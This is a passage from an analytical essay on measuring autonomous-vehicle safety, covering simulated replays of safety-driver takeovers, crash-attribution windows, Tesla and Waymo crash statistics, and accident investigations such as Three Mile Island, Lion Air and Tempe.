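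The same reasoning weakens the SHRP2 result. The predicted total consists of 12.6 collisions in the 17 scenes that ended in a collision and 4.6 in the 65 near misses. The researchers chose this mix to represent the range of human responders. If they had included twice as many near misses of the same kind, the method would have predicted 21.7 collisions, while the actual number would still have been 17. The method still did much better than assuming that nobody reacts, which gave 34 collisions.

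None of these scenes involved a safety driver taking over from software. The researchers excluded their own test recordings because safety drivers react faster than most people and because a takeover interrupts the scene at the most interesting point. The check therefore covers the models of human reactions and crash severity, but not the prediction of what the software would have done.

They then used the method to evaluate a release of Nuro's software on 250,000 miles of recordings from its test cars. Six conflicts that the software started with other vehicles had some chance of ending in a collision. Those chances added up to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 property-damage collisions, or 8.4 collisions per million miles. This rate is not comparable with Waymo's 7.7, which includes contacts that other people started. It also depends on only six scenes, so another 250,000 miles could give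 a very different total. The individual scenes may be more useful to engineers than the rate. With only 0.4 injury collisions expected, a count of actual injury collisions would most likely have been zero, and engineers would have had none to investigate.

### Other people's reactions

Replays depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. In the one head-on contact in Waymo's study, a car was coming the wrong way late at night. In the replay, the software stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The analysts assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react at all, which is plausible, but an alert driver might have swerved and avoided the contact.

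Simulated drivers can also be more careful than real ones. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a test in which one simulated car followed another that braked. With the default settings of a widely used driver model, the cars never made contact because the model keeps very large gaps. The results became informative only after the researchers varied the simulated drivers from timid to aggressive. An evaluator who used the default settings for the car behind could conclude that the software never brakes dangerously.

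One response is to fit the models to real crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave simulated drivers a chance of making mistakes, and set the probabilities from five years of Michigan crash records so that the simulated crashes matched the real ones in rate, type and location. Without such mistakes, a simulation could be safe merely because everyone in it drives perfectly. But a model can match the crash rate of a whole state and still mispredict how people react to a self-driving car that stops for no obvious reason.

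Waymo's third step has a flaw that better reaction models would not fix. Analysts model another road user's reaction only when that person's recorded path overlaps the simulated car's path. Otherwise, they accept the recorded path. Suppose a cyclist is drifting into the car's lane, and the safety driver takes over and sounds the horn. The cyclist hears it and moves back. In the replay, the software drives on without sounding the horn, but the recorded cyclist still moves back, so there is no contact. To catch such cases, analysts would have to model what the cyclist would have done without the horn, even though the replay looked safe. Doing this for all of the more than 27,000 disengagements would be a lot of work, but they could do it for a random sample.

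### When the simulated car leaves the recorded one behind

The sensors recorded the scene from wherever the safety driver took the car. If the driver braked at 5 metres per second squared and the software would have kept the car's speed constant, the simulated car is 2.5 metres ahead of the recorded one after one second, 10 metres after two and 22.5 metres after three. From its new position, its sensors might detect a pedestrian whom a parked van hid from the real car, or lose sight of one whom the real car detected, and the recording can't show which would have happened.

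Short replays limit this problem but don't remove it, because many collisions would happen two or three seconds after the takeover. Software can instead generate the view from the new position, but Roy-Singh and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how realistic such simulations are.

The difference in position also creates false conflicts. If a safety driver had right of way but let another car go first, the software in the replay may take its turn, and the other car then seems to pull out in front of it illegally. In another of Nuro's replays, the software turned right into a gap that traffic had left for a school bus, then stopped unnecessarily. The recorded car behind didn't respond, because in reality there was nothing in front of it. The method gave the conflict an 8.5% chance of injury, and Roy-Singh and colleagues say this kind of mismatch can inflate the risk. They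 accept this because they would rather examine a false alarm than miss a fault. This policy is good for finding faults but biases estimates of the collision rate.

### Developers as their own examiners

Waymo ran its software in its own simulator with proprietary reaction models. It published diagrams of the 11 most significant contacts and invited other researchers to review the data, but those researchers can't rerun the replays. Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, proposes sorting takeovers by what a simulation shows, but concedes that without audits it would be hard to ensure everyone measured the same way.

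Waymo more than doubled its contact count by including simulated contacts, which no regulator could have found in the crash records, so not all of its choices favoured the company. An outside check would still be useful, and wouldn't require Waymo to publish its code. An auditor could choose takeovers at random, supervise the company as it runs the original software on them, and use independently developed models of the other road users.

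### Near misses

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to reporting only the takeovers where simulation shows that the car would otherwise have hit something. For example, a safety driver might take over because the car is going to pass close to a pedestrian. If the simulation shows a gap of 10 or 20 feet, Koopman accepts that the takeover probably shouldn't count. If the gap is one inch, he argues that it should count even though there would have been no collision.

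Errors in the replay strengthen his argument. Suppose predicted gaps have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. If the replay shows a gap of one inch, there is a 47% chance that the car would have hit the pedestrian, but a count of simulated hits records zero. A fractional method could record 0.47 if it allowed for errors in the car's path as well as differences in human reactions. Roy-Singh and colleagues say their framework could include such errors, but they have so far applied it only to differences in human reactions.

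Counting only simulated contacts also misses illegal driving that hits nothing. The van that Seegert and colleagues tested in Munich sometimes misread red lights. At an empty junction, a replay would have shown it driving through a red light without contact. Templeton's scheme has a separate category for takeovers where the simulation shows the vehicle breaking a traffic rule without hitting anything.

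Counting near misses requires deciding how near is too near, and a company could choose a threshold that suits it. Publishing the distribution of predicted gaps would let readers apply their own threshold. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo looks for near misses in its replays, but the study's totals cover only contacts.

### Testing new software on old overrides

Schwall and colleagues chose not to replay the 2019 takeovers with Waymo's latest software because engineers had already used those takeovers to improve it. Waymo adds each disengagement to a library of test scenes, and when a replay reveals a weakness, its engineers use the scene to develop and test a change. The new version will naturally do well on scenes its developers have worked on.

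Suppose the old version has 30 contacts in replays, and engineers revise the software until it avoids 27 of them, which seems to be a 90% reduction. In 30 new situations of the same difficulty, the revised software might avoid only 12 contacts, a real improvement of 40%, because some of the changes work only for one particular junction or one unusual lorry.

Old overrides can make new software look better even if nobody has tuned it on them. Suppose two equally safe versions would each cause 20 contacts over the same million miles, but only 5 of the situations would be the same for both. Safety drivers supervising the old version take over in all 20 situations where it would have caused a contact. When analysts replay those situations with the new version, it causes 5 contacts, which looks like a 75% improvement. Its other 15 would happen where the old version drove well and nobody took over,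 so there is no override to replay.

These errors need different remedies. A company can set aside a random sample of takeovers before its engineers see them, and use each sample for only one test. This stops engineers from tuning the new version to the test, but the sample still contains only situations that were difficult for the old version. To find the new version's own faults, analysts have to replay whole drives, including the stretches without overrides, as Nuro did with its 250,000 miles. Those drives must also be new to the engineers. Setting takeovers aside can also be dangerous, since one of them may reveal a fault that engineers ought to fix immediately.

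Waymo avoided the problem by using the original software, so its figure of 7.7 contacts per million miles applies to the 2019 program. By the time a company has collected and replayed enough takeovers for a precise estimate, it will usually have replaced the software that was in use when they occurred.

The reaction models also need to be tested on new data. One of Nuro's SHRP2 scenes failed a basic check, and the researchers used it to improve their model of evasive manoeuvres. Good results from a later version on the same 82 scenes would have been weaker evidence for the model than good results on new scenes.

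### Predictions and later driverless results

Removing the safety driver is the most direct way to test a replay's predictions. At 7.7 contacts per million miles, Waymo could have expected half a contact in the 65,000 driverless miles of the 2020 study. One occurred, when another car rear-ended a Waymo car. One contact in that distance is compatible with any rate from less than one to more than 80 per million miles, so it hardly tests the prediction.

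*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts, all observed on the road, and no reported injuries in Waymo's first million miles without a safety driver. This is about 2.6 times the rate in the 2020 study, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, none of the 20 was related to an intersection. The 2020 rate for angled contacts, which typically happen at intersections, implies 2.4 in a million miles. If 2.4 were the true average, a million miles would include none about 9% of the time.

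The comparison doesn't show that the replays were wrong, because Waymo had changed its software and by 2023 was running a driverless service in California as well as Arizona. Favaro and colleagues present the two datasets as different kinds of evidence. They expect a developer to rely on supervised driving and simulation before deployment, and more on observed driverless results as its fleet grows.

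No published study, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to have checked replay predictions for one version of the software against driverless results for the same version on the same roads. In a simple design, the company would estimate the contact rate from takeovers, publish the estimate, then remove the safety drivers and count contacts. If the predicted rate was 7.7 contacts per million miles and the true rate was twice that, two million driverless miles would produce about 31 contacts instead of 15, a difference that would usually be large enough to detect.

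The 2020 study had eight contacts, five of them simulated, that were severe enough to set off an airbag, or about 1.3 per million miles. Checking the rate of these serious collisions equally well would take longer, around 12 million miles. The company would have to leave the software unchanged throughout, and if it discovered a dangerous fault, it would have to fix the fault and give up the test.

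## Crash statistics when a person can take control

A crash count doesn't depend on a simulator's assumptions, because every crash in it happened on a real road. But analysts need a rule for deciding which crashes to attribute to the automation. If a driver grabs the wheel one second before hitting a lorry, the automation was off at the moment of impact, although it may have driven the car into danger. Analysts therefore choose an attribution window, a set period before the crash, and attribute the crash to the automation if it was on at any point in that period.

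### Thirty seconds or five

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the automation on also counts. NHTSA kept the 30-second limit in its May 2026 paperwork, which OMB.report reproduces.

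The order covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises, and automated driving systems, which aim to do the whole driving task. Companies must report a Level 2 crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report a crash if a vehicle needs towing or the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They must report crashes with less damage too if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A robotaxi that scrapes a pole can therefore appear in the federal data, while a private car that does the same under driver assistance will not.

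Tesla uses a shorter window for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its Level 2 system for motorways and city streets. aggregoctt's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reports that the company counts a "major collision" when an airbag or similar restraint fires, and attributes it to FSD if the system was active at any point in the previous five seconds. Tesla says this captures crashes in which the driver took over, or the system aborted, shortly before impact. In its impact report for 2020, Tesla said it used the same rule for Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, to keep its statistics conservative.

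Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. This matters most when the automation switches itself off, because the driver's whole response may come after the disengagement. A driver who initiates the takeover has already noticed the danger while the automation was on. Tesla's five-second window therefore includes a crash in which the driver takes ten seconds to notice a stopped lorry and brakes two seconds before hitting it, but excludes one in which the driver takes over in a bad position and struggles with the car for six seconds before the impact.

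In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA reported in 2022 on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the system had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. A count of crashes with the automation on at impact could have left many of these out. This is a good argument for also counting crashes in which the automation was on shortly before impact. But a five-second window would include a typical crash in this group, so the finding is not a good argument for choosing 30 seconds instead.

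### One set of crashes, three results

Suppose the owners of one car model drive 10 million miles with the automation on and 10 million by hand, and have 32 crashes. The automation was on at impact in 8 of them. The driver had taken over in the last 5 seconds before impact in 4 others, and between 5 and 30 seconds before impact in 6. In the remaining 14, the automation had been off for at least 30 seconds. The analyst assigns every crash to either automated or manual driving.

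| Attribution window | Automated-driving crashes | Manual-driving crashes | Automated rate compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (on at impact) | 8 | 24 | 67% lower |
| 5 seconds | 12 | 20 | 40% lower |
| 30 seconds | 18 | 14 | 29% higher |

The cars, drivers and crashes are the same in every row. The window has such a large effect because each crash it adds to the automation's record is removed from the manual one.

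A longer window isn't always better, because it can include crashes unrelated to the takeover. For example, a driver may switch the automation off to leave a motorway and be hit by another car 20 seconds later. The analyst can estimate how many unrelated crashes to expect. If drivers switch the automation off once every five miles, they do so 2 million times. At an average of 30 mph, they cover about 417,000 miles between the fifth and the thirtieth second after switching off. At the manual rate in the last row, 1.4 crashes per million miles, that distance would produce about 0.6 crashes. There were 6, so most of them were probably related to the takeover. The estimate of 0.6 would be too low, though, if drivers tend to switch off in riskier places, such as slip roads and car parks.

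Crashes that drivers prevented are missing from the count, whatever window is used. If the drivers in this example had also avoided 200 collisions by taking over in time, every figure in the table would be the same. The automation alone might have had about 18 crashes or more than 200, and an evaluator would need something like Waymo's simulated contacts to tell which.

### Takeovers before impact in the federal data

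Espeland (2026) sorted 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with automated driving systems, from July 2021 to June 2025, for the NHTSA presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*. The automation had been engaged within 30 seconds of each crash. In 2021, a safety driver deliberately disengaged it before impact in 28% of the crashes, and it was off for other reasons in another 11%. The yearly percentages imply that, across the whole period, the automation was off at impact in about a third of the crashes with a safety driver aboard.

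Leaving those crashes out would change the kinds of crash in the record as well as the number. Espeland counted sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. When a safety driver was aboard, the automated vehicle struck the other one in 1 of 30 sideswipes with the automation on and in 8 of 24 after a deliberate takeover. These counts don't separate harmful takeovers, such as the one before Waymo's Mountain View crash, from takeovers that came too late. But an analyst who kept only crashes with the automation on at impact would lose nine of the ten sideswipes in which a car with a safety driver struck another vehicle.

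The federal data also can't be used to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Some manufacturers' cars transmit crash data within moments, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, so a company with better equipment can appear to have more crashes. Recent totals may also be incomplete. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of how promptly Tesla files its reports (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

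### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

By mid-2026, according to Electrek, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. That makes supervised driving look eight times as safe.

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Tesla calculated the US average by dividing the total distance all vehicles drove by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A crash can disable a car without inflating an airbag, so the baseline includes milder crashes than Tesla counts for its own cars. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made this objection in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) and noted that federal data on airbag crashes were available. The average American car is also more than 12 years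 old and may lack automatic emergency braking.

Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes some of these differences. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the company's February figure for cars driven by hand with active safety features as one major collision per 2.2 million miles. By that comparison, the advantage of supervised driving falls from a factor of 8 to about 2.4, although the two figures are a few months apart.

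Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, also separates collision rates by type of road. In North America in 2025, the major collision rate with FSD was lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on busier urban streets and 40% on local access roads.

All of these figures measure how the driver and the system perform together. They include the benefit of every takeover that prevented a crash, so they can't show how safe the car would be with nobody at the wheel. In the dashboard, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over as one reason for the low collision rates, and argues against judging the system by its manoeuvres alone.

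The European evidence has the same limit. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes than in its manually driven cars, over 63 million miles of customer driving in five countries. Tesla also reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". This wording excludes collisions with other causes, so the claim depends on someone's judgment of the cause. Even if the fleet had no major collisions at all, that would mean little, because only 0.36 would be expected over that distance at the North American rate for manual driving.

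### How drivers choose when to use the automation

Drivers also decide when to switch the automation on, which adds a second bias. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, highways made up 63% of the distance driven with FSD but only 46% of the distance driven by hand with active safety features. If the crash rate were 0.2 per million miles on highways and 1 per million elsewhere, with or without FSD, the overall rate would be about 0.50 with FSD and 0.63 without it. FSD would appear to prevent 22% of crashes even though it had no effect on the crash rate on either type of road.

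Tesla's comparisons within each type of road avoid that error. But the company acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and that these may influence where people engage the system. Someone might use it for nine quiet miles of a commute and drive the tenth, through roadworks, by hand, so that nine easy miles are compared with one hard one. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. If the person drives on, those miles are counted as manual driving.

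People may also switch the automation on when they are tired and would drive badly by themselves, in which case the comparison would understate the automation's benefit. Tesla's figures don't show how often either happens.

Koopman concludes that the safety report Tesla published in November 2025 provides no useful information about FSD's practical safety, and that a fair comparison might or might not find driving with it more dangerous. He objects, among other things, that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be missing from the data. The later comparisons by road type address some of his criticism, but not his objections about selection and missing data. These objections are enough to reject the factor of eight as the effect of switching FSD on, but they don't show that the effect is harmful.

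Tesla could run a much better test by giving a year's free use of FSD to randomly chosen owners who don't have it, then comparing all their crashes with those of a similar group who weren't chosen. Because this comparison counts every crash on both easy and hard miles, whether or not FSD was on, it needs no attribution window, and owners can't distort it by using FSD mainly on easy miles. With 100,000 owners in each group driving 12,000 miles a year, and one major collision per 2.2 million miles, each group would have about 545 major collisions, which would usually be enough to detect a reduction of about 16%. The measured effect would be smaller if many of the chosen owners rarely used the system.

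### Tesla's robotaxis with a monitor aboard

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the car. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one per 55,000 miles. Fortune (2026) counts 14 in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one per 57,000.

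Both rates are rough. With only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The distance is uncertain too. Fortune puts the paid miles through November at about 700,000, which would change the rate for Jacobs's nine crashes to one per 78,000 miles.

Jacobs compares the robotaxis with human drivers, who have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, or a crash about once every 200,000 miles when estimated unreported crashes are included. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because the federal order covers scrapes that few people would report. But it also makes the software look safer by leaving out any crashes that the monitors prevented.

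For months, the public couldn't read descriptions of these crashes because Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep them confidential. In May 2026 the company released all 17 of its narratives. In most of those copied on the website Platform Aeronaut, the automation was driving. In the site's *Report 13781-13645*, a car that met a blocked alley reversed into a wooden electricity pole at 1 mph with the monitor aboard. In *Report 13781-13646*, a car reversing into a parking space hit a kerb at 2 mph. In *Report 13781-13644*, a car made contact at 4 mph as the automation drove it between a parked tow truck and a parked car.

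In two other cases, the robotaxi had stopped at a red light. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13648* involves a city bus, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13237* involves a motor scooter directly behind the car.

### Crashes with a remote operator driving

The narratives also revealed two crashes in which a remote operator was driving (Electrek, 2026). In July 2025, the car wouldn't move forward under automation, so the monitor asked for help. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had passengers.

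A third crash followed in Houston. It was the first for which Tesla listed a remote driver as the operator type, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, gives its number as 13781-15395. Motorhead (2026), in the November newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five such crashes among 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Electrek describes three of the five. The other two depend on Motorhead's reading of the federal files, which an analyst would check before relying on the count.

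According to the newsletter, Tesla reported all five crashes with the automation "verified engaged". Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, on the January crash, carries that label, although according to its narrative a remote operator was in control. The label may still be correct, because NHTSA's definition includes automation that was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. But an analyst who selected crashes by that field alone would blame the software for a collision that happened while a person was driving.

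Every crash in the table below belongs in the record of joint performance. An evaluator of the software has to divide them up.

| What happened | To whom the crash can be assigned |
|---|---|
| The automation drove into a fixed object | The automation, though a monitor aboard also failed to prevent it |
| Another road user hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light | Usually the other road user, but it still counts in the automation's total crash rate |
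| A remote operator drove into something | The remote operator for the impact, and the automation for needing help |
| A person took over seconds before impact | Nobody, without a reconstruction of the crash |

Neither including nor excluding the remote-operator crashes shows how the automation would have performed alone. If nobody had helped in July 2025, the car probably wouldn't have hit the fence, but it might have stood in the road until someone came to move it. An evaluator who removes the crash from the software's record should therefore add the failure to proceed, so that the record still includes the problem that led to the crash.

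### Removing the driver

Driverless operation solves much of this problem because nobody in the car can take over. Analysts don't have to estimate how many crashes a driver prevented, or decide whether a crash after a last-second takeover counts against the driver or the system. In Espeland's data, driverless cars accounted for 5% of federally reported light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025. The increase reflects how much more they were driving.

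The strongest independent comparison so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. It estimated that driverless Waymos were involved in police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower.

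Companies report minor contacts to NHTSA, while state databases contain only human drivers' crashes that were reported to the police. To make the records comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the narratives of the driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of all the automated-vehicle crashes in the study met or might have met this standard. The researchers divided Waymo's reportable crashes by mileage from the company, and the human drivers' crashes by mileage estimates from the Federal Highway Administration.

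The result depends on those judgements, but a moderate error wouldn't reverse it. If the researchers had wrongly excluded one reportable Waymo crash for every two they included, the true rate would still be 52% lower than the human one. A strict reading of the narratives could also make Waymo look worse than it should, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

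Human drivers in the same county may still use different roads or drive in worse weather than Waymo's cars, because Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate. The researchers limit their conclusion to the driverless vehicles they studied. They also say that reading crash narratives by hand can't continue as the number of crashes grows, and they recommend better national data on crashes and mileage.

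A driverless record also includes harm that a person in the car could have prevented. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where Waymo's cars may have contributed, the reviewers usually found that they had been too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place. One car stopped in the right lane of a freeway near San Francisco because it wasn't qualified to drive there. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle hit the Waymo. A safety driver would probably have prevented the crash by driving the Waymo away, so it would not have appeared in a supervised record.

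Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. The Motorhead newsletter counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, or about one per 83,000 miles. That is lower than Fortune's rate of one per 57,000 miles with monitors aboard. The difference doesn't show that the monitors made the cars less safe, because the software changed in the meantime and Tesla decided which cars and streets were ready to go without a monitor. The driverless rate also includes any crashes in those cars while a remote operator was driving.

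### What remote assistance leaves unresolved

Remote workers can help a car that has no one inside. Tesla lets remote operators drive its robotaxis, while Engadget notes that remote workers at other services typically advise the driving software. The newsletter found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is useful evidence that remote drivers didn't cause those crashes, but it doesn't show how many crashes remote advice prevented, because a trip that ends safely produces no crash report.

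Remote advice can greatly affect a fleet's crash count even if nobody outside the car ever steers it. Suppose a driverless fleet covers a million miles, requests advice 2,000 times and has 2 crashes. Suppose also that without an answer, each car would have stayed where it was, and other drivers would have hit 1 in 100 of them. The automation alone would then have had about 22 crashes. If the stopped cars would all have been safe, or would soon have got moving again without advice, it would have had 2.

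To find out which figure is closer to the truth, an evaluator would need at least a record of when the car sent each request, what it was doing, what the person advised and how long the answer took. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a public docket in July 2026 for new federal guidance that includes remote assistance.

The time a vehicle waits for advice from staff could serve as an instrumental variable, much like randomly timed alerts, because a longer wait lets the evaluator see more of what the automation does before the advice arrives. Staff are probably busiest, and waits longest, when traffic is worst, so the evaluator should compare only requests from the same hour and area.

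## Accident investigations and the division of responsibility

Crash databases rarely contain enough detail to determine responsibility for a crash when a person took over seconds before impact. Accident investigators can often determine it, because they spend months on a single event and have recordings, damaged parts and witnesses. Of the three overrides described below, one made things worse, one saved an aircraft but left little trace, and one came too late to change the outcome.

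### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened and failed to close. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. Water escaped through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the water. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. They feared that the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water, would fill completely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says that no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core, and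 that staff took a high level in the pressuriser to mean that the core was covered. It wasn't, and the reactor partially melted down. The small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow. A rough calculation supports this. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps could replace that at their full flow of 1,000 gallons a minute, but not at the reduced rate of 100. Full flow would have raised the pressure and made the leak somewhat faster, but the margin is large. It is also much easier to predict how much water a pump adds than how a cyclist would have reacted to a car.

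This override was therefore harmful. The Kemeny Commission agreed with earlier investigators on that point but objected to their conclusion that operator error was the fundamental cause. Operators had learned to keep the pressuriser from filling, and the regulator had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system rather than small leaks like this one. An evaluator who recorded only "operator error" would learn little about preventing another accident.

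### Lion Air, October 2018

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The flight software behaved as if the nose were dangerously high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly adjusted the trim, the angle of the horizontal tail, to push the nose down. The captain countered these adjustments, then switched off the electric trim. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

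In the maintenance log, the captain reported warnings about airspeed, altitude and the control system. He did not mention that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight, or that he had switched off the trim. Engineers worked on the faults he had reported and cleared the aircraft to fly. The next morning, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The new crew countered it more than 20 times but did not switch off the trim, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

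Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the missing details had made it harder for the engineers and the second crew to respond properly. This counterfactual claim is based on what the maintenance and flight procedures would have required, and nobody can test it by repeating the events.

The evidence that the first override was necessary is unusually direct, because the same aircraft flew with the same fault the next day, nobody switched off the trim, and it crashed. The comparison is imperfect because the crews were different. The second captain also kept control for several minutes by countering each trim movement, so the first crew might have managed to land that way.

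A tally of accidents would count the flight of 28 October as a success. Investigators examined it closely only because the aircraft crashed the next day. Most successful overrides are not followed by a later accident, so accident reports are a poor guide to how often people successfully override an automated controller.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent needless braking, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding,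 and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It based this on an analysis of when the pedestrian became visible and how quickly people react. Evidence about the car's design came from Volvo, whose emergency braking system Uber had disabled during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so this evidence has the same weakness as Waymo's replays. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers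 among the contributing factors.

The driver took over too late to change the outcome, so this is a rare case where we know what harm the automation would have caused alone. But the automation was off at impact, so the death would be counted under manual driving unless the count used an attribution window, which assigns a crash to the automation if it was active shortly before impact.

### The "but for" test

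Lawyers often start by asking, as these investigators did, whether the harm would have occurred but for a person's action. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, note that liability requires the defendant to be a "but for" cause of the injury. The definition of a necessary override reverses this test, since an override is necessary if harm would have occurred without it.

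The "but for" test fails when either of two actions would have been enough to cause the harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which describes a program of the same name for dividing responsibility among the software agents, robots and people involved in an accident, gives an example from a simulated factory. Two agents each send a command that speeds up a machine, and either command alone would bring the machine dangerously close to a worker. Removing just one command would not prevent the harm, so the test clears both agents.

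Audita instead finds the smallest set of actions that would have had to be different to prevent the harm. Each action in the set gets a degree of responsibility of

1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of actions in the set and |W| is the number of other facts that the analyst has to hold at their actual values for the change to prevent the harm. In this case the set contains both commands and no other facts are needed, so each command gets 1/2. With three commands, each sufficient by itself, each would get 1/3.

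Another difficulty arises when the harm required two failures. In another of Du and Chen's cases, a machine follows an earlier command to move while a worker is nearby, and a supervisor who has a duty to stop it does nothing. Changing either the command or the supervisor's inaction would have prevented the harm, so both pass the "but for" test. Both also get a degree of 1, so the test can't divide the responsibility between them. Du and Chen therefore report separately whether each party broke a duty, and here only the supervisor did.

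Some accidents happen only because several failures combine. In Tempe, either better software or an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. The accident at Three Mile Island required both a stuck valve and the reduced flow of water. Such accidents may be more common than those with two causes that were each sufficient. Du and Chen compiled 42 public records of robot accidents, and in every accident with more than one failure, all the failures were necessary. They found no case with two sufficient causes, and took that structure from legal and philosophical writing instead.

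An evaluator who treats these degrees of responsibility as rates of harm can underestimate how often the software would cause harm on its own. Suppose a car's software steers towards a cyclist just as a startled driver turns the wheel the same way, and either action alone would have caused the collision. The software's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but the car would certainly have hit the cyclist if the driver had done nothing. Over ten such collisions, the software's degrees of responsibility would sum to 5, although it would have caused all ten without the driver.

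Audita recovered the intended answer in every structure of its designers' benchmark. This shows that the program calculates its definition correctly, but not that the definition divides responsibility in the right way. All the tests were simulated, and exact results require engineers to rerun every component of the system, which they can't do with a safety driver. Du and Chen replaced the supervisor's failure to act with the response that a written policy required, but a real person might have given that response too late.

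### The ResQu model and a share of zero

The mathematical model by Douer and Meyer, called ResQu (for "responsibility quantification"), measures a person's average influence over many events. It uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The human's unique share in the outcomes is

H(Z | automation) / H(Z),

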